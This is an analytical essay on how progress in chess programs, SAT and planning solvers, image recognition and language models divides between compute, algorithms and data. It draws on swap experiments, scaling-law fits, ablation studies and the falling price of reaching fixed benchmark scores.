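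### Why the regressions credit compute with more

These experiments seem to contradict the regression in which compute accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings. The main reason is omitted-variable bias, since the regression's 242 points per tenfold increase in compute also include the effect of steady progress in programming. Rebel, whose code did not change, gained about 120 points per tenfold increase.

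The 88% also differs in kind from hippke's 23%, because it measures how closely ratings followed compute rather than how much of their rise compute caused.

The level of play explains some of the remaining difference. The regression includes early decades when programs were weak and extra lookahead helped a lot. Belle's results suggest that hardware could have produced most of the progress in those decades. Rebel started above 2,400, where extra lookahead helped an old program much less.

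### Logic problems

Chess might be a poor guide to other skills. One commenter on Christiano's post objected that people study chess because its record is long and steady, which makes it unlike fields where one discovery suddenly made a problem easy. Similar experiments outside chess help answer this objection.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new SAT solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019. The old solvers dated from 1996 to 2003 and the new ones from 2016 to 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

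| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Three old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Three new solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer beat old solvers on the new computer by 94 problems to 80. But when Fichte and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the three solvers in a combination solved it, both combinations solved 124. They concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites the experiment as evidence that algorithms and hardware had equal impact.

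On average, the old solvers solved 27 more problems on the new machine than on the old one, which is 20% of the total improvement of 138. The new solvers solved 97 more, or 70%. About half of the total improvement came only when new solvers ran on new machines, so the large interaction in the chess results isn't unique to chess.

Individual solvers show the adaptation that Christiano asked about. MapleSat19, which won the main 2019 contest, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, four more than Grasp, a solver from 1996. Fichte and colleagues suspected that heavy tuning for modern hardware partly explained MapleSat19's poor result on the old computer. The older solvers differed in how much they gained from faster hardware. Grasp went from 73 problems to 76, while siege went from 37 to 93.

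The choice of problems probably affected these numbers. The researchers wanted problems that were not trivial for new solvers or hopeless for old ones, and they left out recent contest problems partly because many were too large for the 1999 computer. Larger problems might have shown an even bigger advantage from combining new solvers with new machines.

### Planning problems

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues studied solvers for linear and mixed integer planning problems (in the latter, some answers must be whole numbers). To isolate the effect of hardware, they timed the same old code on a Pentium III and a modern processor. The modern processor was about 20 times as fast, though its speed halved when other work kept all its cores busy.

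To isolate the effect of algorithms, they ran old and new solvers on the modern machine. The new solvers were about 9 times as fast for linear programming and about 50 times as fast for mixed integer programming. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounted for 58% of the total speedup in linear programming and 43% in mixed integer programming.

These averages cover only problems that both generations could solve within a day. Of the 240 problems in the newest mixed integer collection, 149 remained unsolved after every old solver had run for 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers typically solved these in less than two minutes.

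When a problem is still unsolved after a day, any speedup calculated from it depends on an arbitrary choice of how much time to count. A common method counts an unsolved problem as having taken the full time allowed. By this method, the new solvers are 37 times as fast on that collection with a one-hour limit and 335 times as fast with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as ten times the 24-hour limit raises the figure to 1,647, and counting it as a hundred times the limit raises it to 8,125. Koch and colleagues therefore reported the 50-fold speedup separately from the newly solvable problems.

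*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) repeats a much larger estimate, that better software made mixed integer solvers 780,000 times as fast between 1991 and 2015. That is a speedup of about 76% a year, compared with 22% in the swap experiment. Part of the gap may be due to faster progress in the 1990s, but the experiment's average also leaves out the problems where new methods helped most.

According to Koch and colleagues, when a hard planning problem first becomes solvable, the reason is almost always a better algorithm. Algorithms and hardware then usually both cut the solving time until the problem becomes easy, after which any further speedup comes mostly from hardware. Hardware will therefore account for more of the measured progress on a test set full of easy problems than on one full of newly solved problems.

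More computing time would not have helped the old solvers much. Only 14 problems took them between 2 and 24 hours, so giving them twelve times as long brought few new solutions. Recent hardware has also added cores rather than speed, and many solver methods can't use the extra cores well.

In 2020 Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs. GPUs were a poor fit because they suit dense calculations, and the matrices in planning problems are mostly zeros. Programmers have since written new methods for GPUs. *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026) reports that one such solver was about twice as fast at high precision as a standard method in Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, across 992 linear problems. The old solvers would have gained nothing from a GPU without being rewritten.

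### A survey of 113 kinds of problem

Researchers tend to run these experiments in fields with a record of progress, which may exaggerate how much algorithms usually improve. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this by covering every important type of problem they found in 57 computer science textbooks. They grouped the algorithms into 113 "families", one for each problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network.

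Sherry and Neil Thompson calculated each algorithm family's improvement from formulas for how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, without running the programs. They then compared that improvement with a standard record of processor speed.

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million items | 15% | 30% |
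| 1 billion items | 28% | 43% |

About half of the families had improved little or not at all. Some may already have had the best possible algorithm, while others may have attracted little attention. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because researchers replaced a method whose computing needs exploded with problem size by one whose needs grew much more slowly. No realistic increase in hardware speed could have produced the same gains on these problems.

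The survey covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, so it leaves out chess programs and neural networks. It also ignores constant factors, such as whether a method needs one step per item or a thousand. Where Sherry and Thompson could check, these factors had not grown systematically, though they make some well-known methods for multiplying matrices impractical.

The results make it unlikely that hardware accounts for one typical share of progress across computing. Exact solutions in the families that barely improved could get faster only on faster machines, so their performance should have followed hardware closely. Hardware was a minor factor in the families that improved most.

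Problem size has the same effect here as the level of play has in chess. For finding the nearest match in a collection, better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of 15 with 100 items and about 4 million with 100 million items. Cheaper computers let people work on larger collections, so part of the benefit of a better algorithm appears only as hardware improves.

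## Separating compute, algorithms and data in systems that learn

A swap experiment on a learned system is expensive because it requires retraining the system, so most researchers have used published results instead. They collect scores for many systems over many years and fit a formula with separate terms for compute, data and time.

### A scaling law with a term for time

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a learned system's error falls as its training grows. For language models the usual measure of error is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law that other researchers had published in 2022:

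loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from results. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so more compute means a larger model, more text or both.

Ho and colleagues then let both error terms shrink over time:

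loss = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since a starting date. If two models have the same size and the same amount of training text but the later one has a lower loss, the fit attributes the difference to a or b. Dividing b by β gives the growth rate of effective data, which is how fast the amount of text would have had to grow for the old method to match the improvement. Dividing a by α gives the same rate for model size, and the sum of the two is the growth rate of effective compute from better methods.

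In a simplified example with made-up numbers, each doubling of compute cuts the excess loss (the part above the floor) by 10%. A model from 2020 has an excess loss of 1.00, and a model from 2022, trained with eight times the compute, has 0.53. The extra compute amounts to three doublings, which should have brought the excess loss down to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. The remaining fall, from 0.73 to 0.53, is as large as three more doublings would have produced, so two years of better methods had the same effect as another eightfold increase in compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss therefore halved every eight months.

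The answer depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each doubling of compute cuts the excess loss by only 5%, the extra compute explains a fall to 0.86, and the rest of the fall is equivalent to more than nine further doublings. Better methods would then account for a gain of over 600-fold instead of eightfold.

### Image recognition

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an earlier estimate without a formula of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They held the level of skill fixed and measured how much compute later methods needed to reach it. Their benchmark was AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 jump in image recognition. Their version of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test photographs. They trained later networks on ImageNet until each one matched this accuracy, and counted the operations. By 2019 the most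 efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months.

That network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes but about 2.6 times as many operations per pass, so it reduced total operations by a factor of only 4.3. All the networks trained on the same photographs, so better data can't explain these reductions. Few later estimates for language models can rule out better data.

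OpenAI compared the 44-fold saving with the 11-fold improvement that Moore's law would have brought over the same years, and concluded that algorithms had contributed more than hardware to progress on heavily funded AI tasks. If anything, this comparison overstates hardware's contribution, because at the rates Coyle and Hampton measured, the cost of computing on GPUs fell only about sixfold between 2012 and 2019.

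The figure of 44 is quite sensitive to training schedules, though. If AlexNet had trained for 62 passes instead of 90, its accuracy would have been 0.3 percentage points lower and the saving would have been 30-fold. A small change to the later networks' training schedule often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

A bigger problem is the choice of accuracy level. AlexNet did something no earlier system could do, and a measure that starts from AlexNet's accuracy leaves out that advance. Hernandez and Brown thought that such first-time achievements probably made up more of the total progress than the later reductions in compute did. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the compute needed to label 60% of photographs correctly at the first guess halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks.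 As in chess, old methods can hardly reach a high level with any practical amount of compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to about a hundred published ImageNet results, with terms for compute, number of training images and year. They estimated that better methods halved the compute required every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They divided the credit for progress using Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could change.

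| Comparison of networks | Algorithms | Compute | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI sums up the results as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. The compute share covers bigger budgets as well as cheaper chips, so the part due to falling prices is smaller than 45%. The algorithms share was smaller in the later comparisons because compute and datasets grew faster in those years. The formula uses a constant rate of algorithmic progress throughout, so the smaller share need not mean that researchers were running out of ideas.

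### Language models

Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores on standard collections of text, and found that the compute needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months. The uncertainty interval for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, so efficiency could have grown by less than 50% a year or by as much as 64-fold. At the central rate, better methods produced a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, compared with roughly a millionfold from additional compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied about 60% of the growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency). Shapley comparisons between individual models attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in loss to compute.

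The 22,000-fold gain is an estimate made by compounding a yearly rate. Nobody has observed a gain that large, and the researchers point out that no pair of models in their data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. There are at least two reasons to distrust the yearly rate.

One problem, shown in the example above, is that underestimating what compute or data can do inflates the credit for algorithms. Whitfill notes that controlled experiments, in which the method stays the same, put β at about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' historical data gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, this would mean that they overstated the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold, and that the compute required halved every six years rather than every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the studies differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models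 in their data.

The other is the assumption that a better method saves the same fraction of compute for a small model as for a huge one. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the exponents α and β changed over time, so that newer methods gained more from each increase in scale. These fitted the data nearly as well as their preferred formula. Historical results therefore can't show which description is right, and finding out required training models with old and new methods side by side.

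### Taking the improvements out again

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer, the type of network most language models have used since its invention in 2017. Then they put older parts back one at a time and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer part | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
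| SwiGLU in place of GeLU (the function that units apply to their inputs) | 1.17-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word order in place of sinusoidal | 1.44-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05-fold |
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| The AdamW training procedure in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |

Even these modest savings were smaller in combination than the separate results implied. When the researchers reversed four changes at once, the network needed only 1.33 times the compute, not the 3.55 times expected from reversing each change alone. They compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

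They also trained an LSTM, the leading type of network for text before the transformer. At small scale, the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Adding other people's estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into pieces and "mixture of experts" (a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network) brought the total gain to 76-fold, about 290 times smaller than the historical estimate of 22,000.

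Training each type of network at a range of sizes revealed most of the missing factor. Tenfold more compute cut the LSTM's excess loss by about 14% and the transformer's by about 19%. The transformer's advantage therefore grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. A transformer with the older parts improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one, so the small changes since 2017 had little effect on that rate.

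A correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text also became more valuable with scale. Under a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times as much compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. The two rules give similar results at the small scales Kaplan's team tested but diverge for large models.

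Extending these trends to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues calculated

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone for 72%. The rest of the historical estimate, a factor of 6.5, could come from better data, smaller innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

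### When the value of a method depends on compute

Effective compute works only if a method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. But with the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues measured, an LSTM would need about 24 times the compute to match the improvement a transformer gets from 10 times the compute. The extra factor of 2.4 appears in a historical analysis as a year's algorithmic progress, even if nobody invented a new method that year.

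The measured rate also depends on the method chosen for comparison. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It grows 0% a year relative to ordinary transformers, because it is always twice theirs. The first figure would badly mislead a forecaster who wants to know how quickly today's methods will improve.

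As in the chess experiments, part of the gain came from combining more compute with better algorithms. The transformer would have been a much smaller advance if compute had stopped growing in 2017, and the extra compute would have achieved less without the transformer.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares algorithmic progress with and without growth in compute, using the larger figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. With the actual growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had been frozen at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain would have come from a single step, the switch to transformers.

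That makes the stopping claim more plausible than Ho and colleagues' constant rate would imply. It doesn't prove the claim, because the next invention could be as important as the transformer at whatever scale is then available. Forethought argues that the past is a poor guide here, since each new scale may make a different set of useful methods feasible. A forecast based on two past innovations can't really rule out either possibility.

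#### How far can small experiments reach?

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments up to around 10^17 operations and extrapolated the trends to about 10^22. When they made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured result at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they changed the slopes without holding any measured result fixed, it ranged from 17-fold to over 2 million-fold. The size of the gain is therefore close to a guess, although the two scale-dependent changes supplied most of it in every case.

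Kaplan's rule went wrong partly because it was extrapolated from models that were too small, which is a reason for caution here too. Gundlach and colleagues also don't know how many developers followed the rule before 2022, so the gain from abandoning it is hypothetical. Thousands of researchers have spent years tuning the transformer, while the LSTM has had much less tuning at large scale, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the difference in slope.

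Some evidence suggests that they underestimated how much depends on scale. They counted mixture of experts as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought cites two studies in which the saving grew with compute. It was 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports two other changes to network design whose savings increase with scale. Slopes can evidently change more than once, which weakens the idea that the transformer was a one-off.

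### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same kind of web text, so they could not test the main rival explanation, that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. The fitted formulas don't settle this either. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, nearly all the gains appeared as more efficient use of text, but better text and a method that learns more from each sentence would both produce that result. Epoch AI also notes that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gains to model size instead.

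In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of the progress credited to algorithms. His best example compares two open models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. They have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributes almost entirely to its data. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge numbers of artificial problems in mathematics, code and general knowledge, made to resemble the tests.

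Millidge acknowledged relying more on experience than on measurements. Qwen3 also learned from more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. He proposed testing this properly by training both old and new architectures on both old and new datasets with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment of this type. They chose a published training recipe and a public text collection to represent each stage from 2019 to 2025, trained models using combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from data was about twice the gain from the recipe.

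Multiplied together, the two savings would be 44-fold. Patel and Han report a yearly rate of 1.57-fold for changing both at once, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But improvements that contribute independently to test scores can still overlap in the compute they save, and these two seem to overlap a good deal.

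Patel and Han's experiment conflicts less with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues than it appears to. Its oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already used a transformer, so the comparison starts after the most valuable change in architecture. Both teams found that later changes in method saved little compute at small scale.

Patel and Han's result may not hold for large models. A small model has limited capacity, so how it uses that capacity matters a lot, while a large one can absorb poor text along with the good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so large models must train on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering helps at low compute but that not filtering is best with enough compute. Patel and Han add that much research on methods has aimed to keep very large training runs from failing, which doesn't help small runs and so doesn't appear in their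 results.

The ranking of datasets also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a later collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the 2019 web text, probably because the test questions were in ordinary English. A programming test might have reversed the order. A dataset can greatly improve one skill while making another worse, which makes progress in narrow skills harder to measure.

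#### Compute hidden in the data

Producing better data sometimes takes compute. Developers increasingly use large models to write training examples for smaller ones, or train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. By the usual count, that is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but this count leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have existed.

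Some of the improvement credited to data is therefore an indirect effect of earlier spending on compute. Developers also pay for data directly. Millidge put the yearly revenue of two data-labeling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from large AI developers. Cheaper chips don't reduce what a developer pays a doctor or a physicist to write exam questions.

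### How wide is the disagreement in 2026?

Epoch AI's 2026 review distinguishes two ways of estimating progress from historical results. One is to find successive models with about the same skill and fit a line to their falling compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this using a combined scale of capability, and requires as few as three models for a line. With so few points, unusual models can dominate the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Repeated every month for a year, that fivefold reduction would be 5^12, or more than 200 millionfold.

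The other way is to fit a formula to all the models at once, as Ho and colleagues did. This makes better use of the data but assumes, wrongly, that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relaxes this assumption by estimating separate effects for the progress that all developers share, for each company and for each model. On mathematics, models near the bottom of the range for model-specific efficiency would have needed 186 times as much compute as models near the top to perform equally well.

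| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range given or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues | Language, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent language models, many tests | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language, methods only, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 |
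| Patel and Han | Language, methods and public data, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.7 |

The ranges are not comparable, because some are confidence intervals and the one for Gundlach and colleagues reflects only the 25% change in slope. Still, the two language studies that trained their own models got lower figures than the two that relied on historical results. Small experiments miss gains that appear only at scale and anything companies keep secret. Historical results include those gains, but they also include the effects of distillation and of training aimed at the tests. The true rate for a typical skill probably lies between the two sets of figures, though I don't expect one rate to fit every skill.

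Epoch AI's review guesses that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year when training after the main stage is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That later training includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, for which developers publish little data on compute. The review calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and notes a problem with its guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10-fold a year implies about a millionfold difference in efficiency between two designs that are not very different. Better data and scale-dependent methods could each explain part of that difference, but the review expresses doubt that they explain all of it.

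This uncertainty also affects forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modeled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress with no additional compute, in effect a test of the stopping claim for the future. Progress kept speeding up in 49% of the simulations. It did so in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for training and experiments, so it doesn't account for methods that improve only with scale.

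The relative importance of compute also differs between the best models and small ones. In the "secret sauce" study, the training compute of the best models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from shared progress or company know-how. Among small models, those other gains outweighed compute. In one comparison, better methods let a later model score slightly higher than an earlier one, 18.0% against 16.6%, with less compute.

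## What a fixed level of skill costs over time

Testing whether chess skill rises as fast as computing gets cheaper required a disputed conversion rate between Elo points and compute. Researchers can avoid the conversion by recording what it costs each year to reach a fixed level of skill, then comparing that cost with the price of computing.

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The price of reaching a given score on a test is therefore

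price of a score = tokens used × operations per token × hardware cost per operation × markup

where the markup is the seller's price divided by the cost of the hardware. If only hardware improved, the other three factors would stay the same. The price of a score would then fall about 1.5-fold a year, as the price of computing on AI chips has since 2023. A much faster fall would mean that the pace claim is wrong for that skill.

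### Three tests over nineteen months

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the price of running AI models on three tests. GPQA-Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions, AIME is a mock mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified consists of problems in real software that models have to fix. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on each test. Archived web pages from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, listed token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The researchers multiplied each token count by the cheapest seller's token price to get the price of running the test. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

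They fitted this formula to each test:

log(price) = constant + a × log(score / (1 − score)) + b × date

The coefficient b measures how fast the price changes at a fixed score. The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a buyer who cares about cost would rarely choose such a model.

| Test | Yearly fall in price, all models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, open models only | 90% interval |
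|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 1.9 to 11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | too few models | – |

For science and mathematics, even the low end of each interval is a faster fall in price than hardware alone would produce. The interval for SWE-bench is so wide that it includes a price increase.

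### Dividing out hardware and competition

Developers of open models publish the finished model, so any company with suitable chips can sell access to it. Competition should keep the price near the cost of the hardware. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used the open-model trend to exclude most of the effect of shrinking profit margins. They then assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year, which means multiplying by 0.7:

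GPQA-Diamond: 4.60 × 0.7 = 3.2

AIME: 4.68 × 0.7 = 3.3

The cited hardware study reports a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar, which is slightly different from a 30% yearly fall in cost. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives 3.5 and 3.6, and dividing by 1.49, the more recent figure for AI chips, gives 3.1 for both. The answer is roughly threefold a year in every case.

Dividing the trend for all models by the trend for open models gives an estimate of what competition added.

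| Yearly factor | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition and margins | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Everything else | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Cheaper hardware accounts for 21% of the fall in the price of a fixed level of skill on GPQA-Diamond and 15% on AIME, measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimates for competition are much less certain, because the intervals for open models and all models overlap widely.

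Gundlach and colleagues call the threefold remainder algorithmic progress, in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation. The remainder also includes any fall in the profit margins of companies that sell open models, and any gain from keeping their chips busier. Some of it may not save total computation. A developer can train a small model for longer so that it matches a larger one, which makes each answer cheaper but raises the cost of training. The price of running a test reflects only the first effect.

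The threefold figure also depends on which models the researchers kept. When they included every open model, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, more slowly than hardware costs. They attribute this to developers also designing models for speed and other skills, which a comparison of price and score on one test misses. Keeping only models that improved on earlier ones is reasonable for a buyer who wants the cheapest way to reach a score, but it is a weaker guide to how efficient the typical new model is.

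### Different skills on the same chips

The same chips can run models that answer questions about chess, physics and algebra. If the price of a fixed level of skill depended only on hardware, it would fall at the same rate in all three subjects.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell 13-fold a year on average, 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The paper describes the average as six times faster than the fall in the price of compute. If that compares rates on a logarithmic scale, the price of compute fell about 1.5-fold a year, and hardware accounts for a sixth of the fall in the price of reaching a given score. That is close to the share in the table above, although the two studies used different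 tests and periods.

Prices for coding vary even more. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved roughly every two months between 2023 and 2025, which is about a 64-fold drop each year. Other ways of fitting the trend give halving times of 1.7 to 2.4 months. Matching GPT-4's score from June 2023 originally cost about 60 cents a task, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, later did it for about a seventh of a cent. These figures use 2025 prices even for older models, which could distort the trend for open models because their sellers change prices more often.

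| Skill | Data | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Roodman and Bye | 16- to 19-fold |
| Competition mathematics | Gundlach and colleagues | 11.7-fold |
| Games | Roodman and Bye | 7- to 10-fold |
| PhD-level science | Gundlach and colleagues | 5.3-fold |
| Fixing software | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.7-fold, very uncertain |
| Unusual machine-learning tasks | WeirdML results | about 64-fold |

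Some of this variation comes from how new each level of skill was. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for something no rival offers. The WeirdML curves start when a model first reached each score, so they include this early, faster fall.

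In an example from Roodman and Bye, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond in early 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall in price. Cheaper chips alone would have brought the price down to about 16 cents.

How fast the price falls also depends on difficulty. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA-Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. The pace claim is therefore nearly right for the easiest level, where price fell only a little faster than hardware costs, and badly wrong for the hardest. In the group scoring 40% to 60%, the price dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open ones, which suggests that competition rather than better technology caused the drop.

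### The best available skill costs more each year

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test, even as the price of any given score fell. Both can happen because the best model keeps changing, and each new one tends to be larger or to reason at greater length. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many, the price of the best result rises tenfold. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

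A buyer who needs a fixed level of skill can wait for its price to fall, while a buyer who always wants the best has to keep paying more. Epoch AI argues that high running costs are therefore less of a lasting burden than they first appear. If the price fell at the average rate that Roodman and Bye found, a $3,000 task would cost about $230 after one year and $18 after two. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the rate applies to such expensive tasks.

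Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores improved with and without an adjustment for price, to find out how much progress came from spending more per run. On GPQA-Diamond, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year without the adjustment and 0.68 with it. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the unadjusted rate and to 66% at the adjusted rate. About half of the measured progress on this test was associated with higher spending per run.

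On the other two tests, the adjustment reduced the rate of progress by only 15% to 20%. A model that cost 10 cents to run on AIME did about as well as one that had cost $1 to run three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and coding without directly making each answer more expensive.

Higher scores went with higher spending in these results, but the results don't show how much of the difference in scores the spending caused. Expensive models often had better training too, and the adjustment would attribute some of the effect of that training to price. The adjustment also made no difference among the seven models that set GPQA-Diamond records, but their prices mostly rose with their release dates, and seven models are too few to separate the effect of price from that of release date.

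Even so, the finding supports the compute claim for inference, because much of the improvement on science questions came with higher spending on computing. A chart of record scores therefore overstates how quickly skill improves on a fixed budget.

### List prices, prices paid and costs

All these studies rely on published prices, which can change for reasons unrelated to technology. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's post asked how the curve would look if it included AI companies' losses. If a company sells at a growing loss, the price of a skill can fall without any improvement in methods or chips. Subsidies are less likely to distort the prices of open models, because companies have less reason to subsidize a model that others can also sell. Open-model prices still fell more than fourfold a year at the market's efficient frontier.

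*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates the price per token, adjusted for capability, across the whole range of models for sale, not just the cheapest. That price fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. By Epoch AI's measure, the price of computing on AI chips fell about 33% a year, which is well within that interval, so the pace claim could be right by this index.

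Shorter answers may explain part of the gap between Zhu's 40% and the 13-fold fall in the other series. A strong new model may reach an old score with a much shorter answer, and a price per token doesn't capture that saving. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's work, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

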